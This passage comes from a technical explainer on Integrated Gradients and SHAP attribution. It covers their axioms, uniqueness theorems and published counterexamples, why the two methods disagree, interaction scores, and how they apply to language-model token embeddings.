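All of these methods depend on having the right graph. If x2 were the cause and x1 the copy, the causal scores for the model that uses only x1 would change from (1/2, 0) to (1/4, 1/4), even though the model and data would be the same. The 2022 survey notes that the graph is unknown in the vast majority of applications, so it recommends marginal and conditional SHAP as the more practical choices.

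## What do the axioms require, and do they leave only one method?

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not each feature's share. Both 2017 papers narrow the choice with further axioms, rules that a method should satisfy for every model and input. If only one method satisfies a short list of reasonable rules, nobody has to choose a method by looking at attribution maps. Sarpong and Commey add that axioms are a more stable basis for comparison than benchmarks, because a proof that a method satisfies an axiom holds for every dataset.

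### Six axioms from the Integrated Gradients paper

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in the output, f(x) − f(x′), which gradient times input fails to do in the running example. Integrated Gradients satisfies it for ordinary networks, though not for every function the 2017 paper allows. Lerma and Lucas give a counterexample in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021): Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. ReLU networks avoid this problem because there is a limit to how steep they can be.

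Linearity requires that if a model is the weighted sum a × f + b × g, each feature's score is the same weighted sum of its scores for f and g. For example, the scores for an average of two models must be the averages of their scores. Rescaling the scores from gradient times input can correct their total, but it breaks this rule. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the rescaled scores are (1, 0) for x1² and (0, 1) for x2, so linearity requires (1, 1) for x1² + x2. But gradient times input gives (2, 1) for that sum, which rescales to (4/3, 2/3).

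The dummy axiom, or Sensitivity(b), requires a score of zero for any feature that the function doesn't depend on. Without this axiom, an explanation could credit an input that the model ignores. Dividing the change in output equally among all the features breaks the axiom, although it satisfies completeness, linearity and symmetry.

Two features are symmetric if swapping them never changes the output, as with x1 and x2 in x1 × x2. The symmetry axiom requires them to get the same score when they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. A curved path can violate this axiom. For x1 × x2 at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), Lerma and Lucas show that x1's score is the area under the path within the unit square and x2's score is the area above it. The straight line gives each feature 1/2, but the curve x2 = x1² gives x1 only 1/3.

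Sundararajan and colleagues treat the other two axioms as fundamental. Sensitivity(a) requires a feature to have a non-zero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. Gradients violate it for 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where the slope is zero. Two older methods, deconvolutional networks and guided back-propagation, also violate it because they pass credit back only through ReLUs that are on at the input.

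Implementation invariance requires the same scores for any two networks that give the same output for every input. A network may have more parameters than it needs, so training can reach different parameter values that compute the same function, and the explanation shouldn't depend on which ones it reaches. DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and Deep SHAP break this axiom because they replace slopes with the effects of large steps, for which the chain rule doesn't hold in general.

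### Two more from the SHAP paper

Lundberg and Lee state three properties. The first, local accuracy, is the same as completeness. The second, missingness, requires a score of zero for any feature absent from the input being explained, such as a word that doesn't occur in a film review. The dummy axiom instead applies to features that the model ignores. Dividing the total equally among all features violates both missingness and the dummy axiom.

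Consistency requires that if adding a feature raises the output by at least as much in one model as in another, whichever other features are present, the feature's score must be at least as high in the first model. Without this rule, a feature's score could fall when a model is changed to rely on it more. Gradient times input violates consistency even with a single feature. As x goes from 0 to 2, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises by 1 and x/4 rises by only 1/2, but at x = 2 the method gives x a score of 0 for the first function and 1/2 for the second.

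### Three from cost sharing

When features vary continuously, infinitely many methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore took three more axioms from the cost-sharing literature.

Affine scale invariance requires the scores to stay the same when a feature's unit or zero point changes, as long as the model and the baseline are adjusted to match. For example, the scores should be the same whether a model takes temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The plain gradient violates this axiom because the slope per degree Celsius is 1.8 times the slope per degree Fahrenheit.

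The axiom covers only linear conversions. For example, the volume of a box with a square base is side² × height. With both lengths equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 to the side and 1/3 to the height. If the input is the area of the base instead of its side, the area and the height get 1/2 each, although the box is the same.

Proportionality requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Investors in a common fund might similarly expect the same return on every dollar. The running example depends only on x1 + x2, so its scores at (2, 1) must be in the ratio 2 to 1. The SHAP scores of (3/2, 1/2) violate proportionality because their ratio is 3 to 1.

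Demand monotonicity requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it while the others stay fixed never lowers its score. Integrated Gradients violates this for min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0). At (0.9, 1), x1 is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so it scores 0.9. Raising x1 to 1.1 makes x2 the smaller number all along the line, so x1's score drops to 0.

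The table matches the names in the two 2017 papers and shows which axioms each method satisfies. A dash means the paper doesn't use the axiom.

| Axiom | Name in the Integrated Gradients paper | Name in the SHAP paper | Integrated Gradients | Baseline SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Completeness | Local accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | Linearity | – | Yes | Yes |
| Dummy | Sensitivity(b) | – | Yes | Yes |
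| Symmetry | Symmetry-preserving | Described as redundant | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitivity(a) | Sensitivity(a) | – | Yes | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Implementation invariance | – | Yes | Yes |
| Missingness | – | Missingness | Yes | Yes |
| Consistency | – | Consistency | No | Yes |
| Affine scale invariance | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Proportionality | – | – | Yes | No |
| Demand monotonicity | – | – | No | Yes |

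Integrated Gradients violates consistency because it uses the function's values between the baseline and the input. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), adding x2 changes both x1 × x2 and x1² × x2 by 0 if x1 is absent and by 1 if it is present. Consistency therefore requires x2 to get the same score in both functions, but Integrated Gradients gives it 1/2 in the first and 1/3 in the second.

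Marginal SHAP keeps the dummy property and linearity, but it satisfies symmetry only if swapping the two features being compared leaves the background distribution unchanged. In another example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the function is x1 + x2, the input is (2, 2), and each feature independently takes the value 1 or 2. If x1 equals 2 with probability p and x2 equals 2 with probability q, the scores are 1 − p and 1 − q, so the feature whose value is rarer gets the higher score. Conditional SHAP can also break the dummy axiom, as it does with duplicate features.

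### Shapley's uniqueness proof

For a given value function v, the Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry. The proof breaks v down into games so simple that the axioms determine their scores directly.

Pick a group of features T and a number c. In the simple game for T, the output is c if every member of T is present and 0 otherwise. Three of the axioms settle the scores:

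1. A feature outside T never changes the output, so by the dummy axiom it scores zero.
2. The members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they all get the same score.
3. By completeness the scores add up to c, so each member gets c divided by the number of features in T.

Every value function with v(∅) = 0 is a sum of such games. (If v(∅) isn't zero, we can subtract it first.) We find the numbers by starting with the smallest groups. The number for a single feature is the value of that feature alone, c_i = v({i}). The number for a pair is the pair's value minus the numbers for its two features, v({i, j}) − c_i − c_j. In general, c_T equals v(T) minus the numbers for all the smaller groups inside T. With these numbers, the games add up to exactly v.

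By linearity, the scores for v are the sums of the scores in the simple games:

φ_i = sum over all groups T that contain i of c_T / |T|.

This leaves at most one method. The average over all orders satisfies the four axioms, so it is that method. This average divides each joint effect equally, as in the version of the definition Enouen and Liu recommend.

The uniqueness proof takes the value function v as given, so it can't be used to choose v. Baseline, marginal and conditional SHAP each use a different v, and each is the only method that satisfies the axioms for its own v. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that uniqueness is therefore meaningless as a reason to prefer any of them.

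The proof also doesn't exclude Integrated Gradients, which isn't limited to the values v(S). Swapping the continuous inputs x1 and x2 in x1² × x2 changes the function, so symmetry doesn't determine how to divide the output between them. Any fixed mixture of Integrated Gradients and baseline SHAP, such as the average of their scores, also satisfies all four axioms.

### The axiom missing from the SHAP paper

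Lundberg and Lee rely on a different derivation of Shapley values. In 1985, Peyton Young derived them from completeness, symmetry and a version of consistency, without assuming linearity or the dummy axiom. Lundberg and Lee replaced symmetry with missingness and stated that symmetry was redundant in their setting. Under their theorem, therefore, only one explanation of the form they consider satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency.

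That is false, as Sundararajan and Najmi show with x1 × x2 × x3, where all three features equal 1 and the baseline is 0. Consider a method that always adds the features in the order x1, x2, x3 and gives each one the change it causes. The output stays at 0 until x3 arrives, so the scores are (0, 0, 1), while the Shapley values are 1/3 each. The fixed-order method nevertheless has all three properties:

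- **Local accuracy:** The changes along the order add up to the total change.
- **Missingness:** An absent feature causes no change.
- **Consistency:** If a feature's effect is at least as large in one model as in another for every set of other features, this is also true at its fixed place in the order.

Restoring symmetry to the list repairs the theorem, and the error doesn't affect any calculated SHAP value. The theorem needs symmetry because it is the only one of Young's axioms that rules out favouring features by their position. Some users may want to favour features this way, and asymmetric Shapley values deliberately give up symmetry to add causes before their effects.

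### The theorem borrowed for Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues first state that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. They cite a cost-sharing theorem that Eric Friedman published in 2004 for this claim and give no proof of their own. They then argue that their method, Integrated Gradients, is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

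Lundstrom and colleagues prove in their 2022 paper that, under the dummy and linearity axioms, a feature's score can depend only on the baseline, the input and the function's slopes with respect to that feature. Suppose that two functions f and g have the same slope with respect to feature i at every point. Then f − g doesn't depend on feature i, so the dummy axiom gives the feature a score of zero for f − g. By linearity, its scores for f and g are equal.

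Friedman's theorem goes further, but only for cost functions, which are smooth, equal zero when nobody demands anything, and never fall when demand rises. It also assumes that nobody's share of the cost is negative. Under these conditions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. On a monotone path, no feature's value reverses direction between the baseline and the input.

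Networks can have falling outputs and negative scores, and Lundstrom and colleagues show that Friedman's result then no longer follows, because paths that turn back also satisfy the axioms. In their counterexample, the function is x1 × x2, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 0). The path goes round three sides of the unit square:

| Stage of the path | Change in output | Feature that gets the credit |
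|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (0, 1) | 0 | – |
| (0, 1) to (1, 1) | +1 | x1 |
| (1, 1) to (1, 0) | −1 | x2 |

The scores are (1, −1). The product never falls when either feature rises, so neither a monotone path nor an average of such paths could give a negative score here. The first step of the 2017 argument is therefore false if "path methods" means monotone ones, as the paper's description and figure suggest.

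The same path is a counterexample to another remark in the 2017 paper, that completeness implies Sensitivity(a). For x1 × (1 − x2), the output rises from 0 to 1 between the same two points, which differ only in x1. But the output changes only on the last side of the square, where only x2 varies, so x2 gets all the credit and x1 scores zero. Lundstrom and colleagues note that the implication does hold for monotone paths, on which a feature that starts and ends at the same value always scores zero.

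Later work still uses the uniqueness claim. Zhuo and Ge cite it in 2024 when they introduce the axioms for IG², and the forum post *Interpretability* uses Friedman's theorem to argue that Integrated Gradients is the only method that is consistent under changes of coordinates.

Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is an average over paths that may turn back. Any such result would need a limit on the paths' length. For x1 × x2, each clockwise trip round the unit square adds 1 to x1's score and subtracts 1 from x2's. Ten trips followed by the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) would give scores of 10.5 and −9.5. These have the correct total of 1, and the method still satisfies all four axioms.

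### Symmetry doesn't require a straight line

The second step of the 2017 argument also fails. Lerma and Lucas prove that, on a strictly monotone path, two features with the same starting and final values must move together to preserve symmetry. If the features differ in either value, the axiom does not restrict the path, so the path can curve.

In a simple example from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, the shape of the path depends on how far each feature has to move. With a baseline of zero, feature i has the value x_i × t^(x_i²) as t runs from 0 to 1. Two features that both go from 0 to the same value always move together, so the method preserves symmetry. In the running example, however, x1 follows 2t⁴ while x2 follows t. The ReLU switches on at about t = 0.65, and the scores are roughly (1.65, 0.35) instead of (4/3, 2/3).

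They also tried a stronger version of symmetry, which requires that swapping the values of two interchangeable features also swaps their scores. This version still allows curved paths, as long as the path for the swapped values mirrors the original.

Lerma and Lucas call their own curved path artificial and say that abandoning the straight line needs some justification. But researchers have proposed curved paths for practical reasons. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that Guided Integrated Gradients is symmetric because interchangeable features get equal scores if their values agree all along the path. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that, under its axioms for a fixed path, adding up gradients along that path is the only possible rule. It concludes that only the choice of path remains open.

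### Axioms that do leave only one method

To repair the first step, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input, the axiom requires that no score be negative, because moving a feature towards its input value never lowers the output. This requirement excludes the path round the square, which gave x2 a score of −1 for the product.

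For smooth networks, completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity hold together exactly when the method is an average of monotone path methods. The proof turns the network into a cost function:

1. Shift and flip the features so that the baseline is zero and every feature rises towards the input.
2. Add a linear function steep enough that the total never falls. This is possible because a smooth function's slopes are bounded on a bounded region.
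3. Apply Friedman's theorem to the total.
4. Subtract the scores of the linear function, which the axioms already determine.

The result extends to networks with ReLUs if almost none of the paths' length lies on kinks.

Baseline SHAP is also such an average, taken over all n! paths that move the n features one at a time. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn single out Integrated Gradients by considering only methods that use one monotone path and by requiring affine scale invariance as well as symmetry. Affine scale invariance lets us choose units in which every feature runs from 0 to 1. All the features then start and end at the same values, so symmetry requires them to move together, which makes the path a straight line. The curved path above violates affine scale invariance. When measured in units of two terabytes, x1 also runs from 0 to 1, but the scores change from (1.65, 0.35) to (4/3, 2/3).

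The restriction to a single path has a practical justification, since following one path is cheap. It doesn't follow that one path explains a prediction better than an average over many. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore give three characterisations that don't assume a path at all:

- Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality.
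- For smooth functions, it is the only method that satisfies linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity. The last of these says that if one feature's slope is never greater than another's, its score per unit of change can't be greater either. The comparison can be between features of the same model or of two different models. An adapted version covers ReLU networks.
- For smooth functions that a power series can represent, it is the only method that divides every product of powers in proportion to the exponents and whose scores for a function are the limit of its scores for better and better polynomial approximations.

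The first of these corrects an earlier result. Sundararajan and Najmi had claimed that only Integrated Gradients satisfies linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, proportionality and symmetry. But reversing the sign of every Integrated Gradients score gives another method that satisfies all five. The claim relies on a theorem that any linear, scale-invariant attribution is the difference between two sets of cost shares. Lundstrom and colleagues refute this theorem with a one-feature version of the same reversal. Adding non-decreasing positivity repairs the theorem, because it rules out negative scores when the output only rises.

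Each repaired result relies on an axiom that is close to its conclusion. In the running example, both features have the same slope everywhere, so symmetric monotonicity requires equal scores per unit. Integrated Gradients gives each feature 2/3 per unit, while baseline SHAP gives 3/4 to x1 and 1/2 to x2. Similarly, accepting that x1 should get a hundred times as much credit as x2 for x1¹⁰⁰ × x2 means rejecting the equal split that baseline SHAP gives when the baseline is zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the uneven split more equitable, but that is a judgement about what the scores should measure, and the proofs can't justify it.

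### Do the axioms suit explanations?

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the Shapley framework has mathematical properties that people may not expect of an explanation, and that the underlying game doesn't suit what people use the scores for. It advises against Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

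Linearity and completeness suit the division of money. Under linearity, a customer who owes 3 dollars on one bill and 2 on another owes 5 in all. Under completeness, the customers' shares add up to the full amount of each bill. It is less obvious that the reasons for a prediction should add up in the same way.

The axioms don't determine which scale of the model's output to divide among the inputs. Suppose that a loan model's log odds of default are −3 + 4x1 + 2x2, with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0). If we explain the log odds, baseline SHAP gives scores of 4 and 2, so x1 gets 67% of the total. If we explain the probability, the scores are about 0.68 and 0.22, and x1 gets 76%. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness, each on its own scale. Whether the linearity axiom applies can also depend on the scale. A model that averages the probabilities from two other models is a linear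 combination of them on the probability scale but usually not in log odds.

Sundararajan and Najmi defend linearity by describing attributions as "a kind of forced linearization of the function", because a list of scores that add up is a linear summary. If part of the function is already linear, the summary should preserve that part. They defend completeness as part of the question being asked, since the aim is to divide the whole difference between the prediction and the reference among the inputs.

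The reply about linearity is convincing for structure that a developer would recognise, such as an average of several models. But Shapley's proof also applies linearity to a division of the value function into as many as 2^n − 1 simple games, which need not correspond to any part of the network. So one could accept linearity for averages of models but doubt that it should determine every score. Rejecting linearity altogether wouldn't be enough to avoid Shapley values, because Young's proof uses consistency instead. A critic would also have to reject consistency, symmetry or completeness.

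Completeness is easier to defend as the definition of a particular task, such as accounting for every dollar of an insurance premium. A developer who just wants to know which features to inspect may need only a ranking, and the axiom gives little reason to trust one ranking over another.

According to Sarpong and Commey, asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also doubt that there is a single best attribution method. They admit that proportionality seems more natural for dividing costs than for explaining models, and expect other properties to favour other methods in some applications. Friedman and Hervé Moulin proved in 1999 that no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property.

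## Why do Integrated Gradients and SHAP give different answers for the same function?

In the running example, f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at (2, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (4/3, 2/3) and baseline SHAP gives (3/2, 1/2). Both methods add up the changes in the output from the baseline to the input, and they differ only in the route they take between the two.

If the two features are the axes of a graph, the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a rectangle, and the other corners are (2, 0) and (0, 1). Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal from the baseline to the input. Baseline SHAP follows the edges, once through (2, 0) and once through (0, 1), and averages the two results. With n features, the rectangle becomes a box with 2^n corners and n! such routes along its edges, but Integrated Gradients still follows a single diagonal.

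The two methods therefore depend on the network's behaviour at different inputs. Changing the network's output only near (2, 0) would change the SHAP scores but not the Integrated Gradients scores. For a photograph with a black baseline, the points on the diagonal are dimmed copies of the photograph, while most corners are mixtures of black pixels and pixels at their original brightness. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the mixtures less realistic, although a network may never have seen a nearly black photograph either.

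### From the edges to the diagonal

Sundararajan and Najmi explain that baseline SHAP turns into Integrated Gradients when the features are cut into small steps. The procedure divides each feature's change into m equal steps, treats every step as a separate feature, computes the Shapley values, and adds them up for each original feature. With m = 1, this is ordinary baseline SHAP. With a larger m, each route is a staircase through the inside of the box. A random order usually mixes the features' steps fairly evenly, so most staircases stay close to the diagonal, and they get closer as m grows. If the function is smooth, the scores approach those of Integrated Gradients.

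Take x1² × x2 at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). Each step of x2 raises the output by x1²/m, where x1 is the value that the first feature has reached by then. In a random order, x1 is equally likely to have taken 0, 1, ..., or m of its steps. Averaging x1² over these possibilities gives x2 a score of 1/3 + 1/(6m), and x1 gets the rest:

| Steps per feature (m) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
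| 1 (baseline SHAP) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.665 | 0.335 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.667 | 0.333 |

Shapley values can also be computed along a diagonal, a method that *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) traces to a 1972 paper by Guillermo Owen. The method replaces the network with a function that has the same outputs at the corners of the box and is multilinear, meaning that it changes at a constant rate when any one feature changes and the others stay fixed. Integrated Gradients on this replacement gives the baseline SHAP scores of the original network. In the running example, if t1 and t2 are the fractions of the way that x1 and x2 have moved from the baseline to the input, the replacement is t1 + t1 × t2, which equals 0, 1, 0 and 2 at the four corners. Its average slopes along the diagonal with respect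 to t1 and t2 are 3/2 and 1/2, which are the SHAP scores.

The two methods therefore agree whenever the model is multilinear between the baseline and the input. For the cost of the foreign purchase, amount × price × exchange rate, baseline SHAP gives the same 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1 as Integrated Gradients. Linear models are also multilinear, and *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) treats the methods' perfect agreement on a linear classifier as a check on the code, not as a finding. When a small ReLU network replaces the linear classifier, the scores can and do diverge. If the methods disagree, then somewhere between the baseline and the input the output changes nonlinearly as one feature changes and the others stay fixed.

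### Three disagreements

All three functions in this table have a baseline of (0, 0):

| Function | Input | Integrated Gradients | Baseline SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(x1, x2) | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| x1² × x2 | (1, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| (x1 + x2)³ | (5, 1) | (180, 36) | (170, 46) |

The minimum could be the number of bicycles that a workshop can build from 1 frame and 3 pairs of wheels. Along the diagonal, which Integrated Gradients follows, the stocks of frames and wheels grow in proportion. Frames are always scarcer, so only an extra frame would allow another bicycle, and frames get all the credit as the bottleneck. Along the edges, which SHAP uses, one part arrives in full before the other. The workshop can't build anything until the second part arrives, so the second part gets the credit. Each part comes second in one of the two orders, so SHAP credits both, which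 reflects the workshop's need for both.

Sundararajan and Najmi use the same function at (5, 1) but report baseline SHAP scores of 2.5 and −1.5, while their own formula gives 1/2 each. The reported scores would be correct if an absent feature were left out of the minimum instead of being set to its baseline value of 0, because x1 alone would then give 5. They interpret the negative score as x2 "trying to decrease" the minimum, but raising x2 from its baseline of 0 can never lower the minimum.

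For products of powers there is a general rule, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state. Let the function be x1^m1 × x2^m2 × ... × xn^mn, with a baseline of zero and M as the sum of the exponents. At a fraction α of the way along the diagonal, feature i's slope times its total change is m_i × f(x) × α^(M − 1). Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

IG_i = (m_i / M) × f(x).

Integrated Gradients thus divides the output among the features in proportion to their exponents, while Baseline SHAP divides it equally among all features with a non-zero exponent, as it does for x1 × x2 × x3.

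The rule also explains the scores for the cube. At (5, 1), the terms of x1³ + 3x1²x2 + 3x1x2² + x2³ are 125, 75, 15 and 1. Both methods give the 125 to x1 and the 1 to x2. Integrated Gradients also gives x1 two thirds of the 75 and one third of the 15, for a total of 180, while SHAP gives x1 half of each, for a total of 170.

Sundararajan and Najmi find Integrated Gradients' answer "a bit more principled" for the cube, because its scores of 180 and 36 are in the same ratio as the inputs, 5 and 1, but they see no obvious winner for the minimum. The axioms of proportionality and demand monotonicity formalize these preferences but don't settle which method is better. A more practical way to choose is to consider whether values between the baseline and the input are meaningful. A loan can be half as large, so the points on Integrated Gradients' diagonal describe real loans. SHAP's corners are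 better suited to text, because a word is either in a sentence or not.

### What both methods lose

Even when the two methods agree, they can give the same scores to functions that behave differently. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), x1 × x2 and (x1 + x2)/2 both output 1, and both methods give both functions scores of (1/2, 1/2). But if x2 returns to 0, the product drops to 0 and the average only to 1/2. The scores don't show this difference, which arises because the product depends on the two inputs jointly.

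In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) trained a network on "exclusive or", where the output is high if exactly one of two features is on. When both are on, the output is as low as at the all-zero baseline, and Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of zero, as when both are off. Each feature would raise the output on its own, but together they cancel. Baseline SHAP also gives both a score of zero, because it averages each feature's effect when switched on first (+1) and second (−1).

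Interaction scores restore some of this information by giving credit to pairs of features as well as to single ones. The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues gives each feature only the effect it has when added to nothing, v({i}) − v(∅). For a pair, it measures how much the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects:

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

Here T is the set of features that come before both i and j in a random order, and the pair's score is the average over all orders. In the running example, x1 gets 1, x2 gets 0 and the pair gets 1. The pair's score is the extra effect that the Shapley values split equally between the two features.

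Integrated Hessians, the method of Janizek and colleagues, applies Integrated Gradients to its own output. The score of feature i is itself a function of the inputs, so the method can ask how much feature j contributed to it. For two different features, the answer is

Γ_ij = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ.

The second derivative measures how feature i's slope changes as feature j changes. The method gives a pair the sum of Γ_ij and Γ_ji, and what remains of each feature's score is its main effect. The table applies both methods at (1, 1), with x1 + x2 − 2x1x2 as a formula for exclusive or:

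| Function | Ordinary scores (both methods) | Shapley-Taylor: x1, x2, pair | Integrated Hessians: x1, x2, pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 × x2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| x1 + x2 − 2x1x2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1, −2 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 |

Shapley-Taylor and Integrated Hessians both distinguish the three functions, but Shapley-Taylor attributes all of the product to the interaction between the two inputs, while Integrated Hessians attributes only half of it to the interaction.

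Interaction scores can show how a real network combines words. Janizek and colleagues compared two networks on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pre-trained language model, correctly classified it as positive, and the interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive. A simpler network trained from scratch classified it as negative, and most of its interactions were negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad".

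### The cost of interaction scores

Scoring pairs makes the explanation much longer. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and the 150,528 numbers in a typical input picture form about 11 billion. It also takes a lot of computation. Janizek and colleagues estimated that an older measure, the Shapley interaction index, would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each, even with sampling. Integrated Hessians was slower than the alternatives for small numbers of features but scaled better to large ones. It doesn't work directly on a ReLU network, because the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the user first replaces each ReLU with a softplus curve, which doesn't require retraining. In the running example, the scores then approach 1.09 for x1, 0.42 for x2 and 0.49 for the pair as the curve gets sharper.

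Computing the Shapley-Taylor index exactly takes exponential time, so for text, Dhamdhere and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to select a few influential words and looked for interactions only among those. This shortcut could miss the cases that make interaction scores necessary, because both inputs to an exclusive-or function score zero and would not be selected.

Pair scores also lose information about larger groups. For x1 × x2 × x3 at (1, 1, 1), Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3, even though no pair has an effect without the third feature. The function (x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3)/3 gets the same scores. Scoring triples would distinguish the two functions but make the explanation even longer.

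*Faith-Shap* (2022) and *SHAP-IQ* (2023) describe several interaction indices, each the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms, so the user again has to choose a method. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair in x1 × x2 × x3 a score of 1/2, so the pairs add up to 3/2 although the output is 1. Shapley-Taylor scores add up to the correct total, but they violate another axiom, which relates the scores of larger groups to those of smaller ones.

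### How often do methods disagree in practice?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. By disagreement, they meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked features in a different order or gave them opposite signs. Nearly all of them thought the raw scores from different methods were not comparable.

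The researchers then measured disagreement in those terms for six methods, including Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP, on four datasets:

- On a network trained on the records of criminal defendants, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for at least some defendants.
- On a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. Kernel SHAP's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.113, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.
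- On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large patches. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had one of 0.001.

These figures probably exaggerate the conflict. Two of the six methods, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, measure slopes instead of shares of the output. On the tabular data, both consistently disagreed with Integrated Gradients, while gradient times input agreed with it strongly. Requiring the same word in the same position is also strict, and Krishna and colleagues found somewhat more agreement when they used a measure that gives partial credit for nearby positions. Kernel SHAP's low figure on news articles may partly reflect sampling error. It used 500 samples for texts of about 44 words, or roughly 11 per word, compared with about 100 per feature in the tests by Fumagalli and colleagues.

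More recent results also vary with the methods compared. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) examines networks that detect depression from recordings of brain activity. Integrated Gradients ranked the features much as two other methods did, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.89, while Deep SHAP gave noticeably different results. Because Deep SHAP depends on how a network's calculations are arranged, we can't conclude that Shapley values themselves caused the difference.

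### How do practitioners choose?

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of explanations chosen because they strongly disagreed. Twelve of the 25 had taken part in the interviews. When participants saw a conflict, they could pick one explanation or answer "it depends". They picked Kernel SHAP in 67% of the conflicts that involved it and gradient times input in only 7%. In about a third of their reasons, participants cited the method's theory or publication date. In another third, they said the explanation matched their intuition, and in 23% they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

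Matching intuition is a poor test of an explanation, because a faulty model may rely on features that nobody would expect. The theory doesn't show which explanation to trust either, since each method is the only one that satisfies its own axioms. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, 7 relied on personal rules of thumb, 5 had no clear way to resolve the conflicts, and only 2 proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

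Some researchers run both methods and look for agreement. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) uses both to compare a text classifier's evidence with human judgements, on the grounds that agreement makes it less likely that the conclusions depend on one method. This is a reasonable way to check whether the results depend on the route each method takes from the baseline to the input. It can't detect errors that the methods share, such as an unsuitable baseline or a hidden interaction, and it is uninformative on a multilinear model, where the methods always agree. Krishna and colleagues suggest deciding first what the explanation should achieve and then choosing the method that does it best.

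## How are the methods applied to language models and to a network's internal parts?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. In the model BERT-base, each embedding has 768 entries. A text-generating model turns the embeddings of a prompt into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

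A word can't change gradually, but the entries of its embedding can, so Integrated Gradients works on those. This gives 768 scores per token, and since a single entry rarely means anything to a reader, the usual practice is to add them up:

score of token i = sum over entries d of IG_(i,d).

By completeness, the token scores then add up to the change in the output between the baseline and the prompt. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, instead square the entries' scores, add them and take the square root. If two entries score 3 and −3, their sum is 0, but this measure is about 4.2. The measure is never negative, so it can't show that a token lowered the output, and it doesn't satisfy completeness.

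### Which output do the scores explain?

The simplest output to explain is the logit of one token. But adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a word can raise a token's logit without making the token more likely. Explaining the difference between two logits, such as those of a right and a wrong answer, avoids this problem. The log-probability of an answer with several tokens is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. By linearity, each input's score for the answer is the sum of its scores for the answer's tokens.

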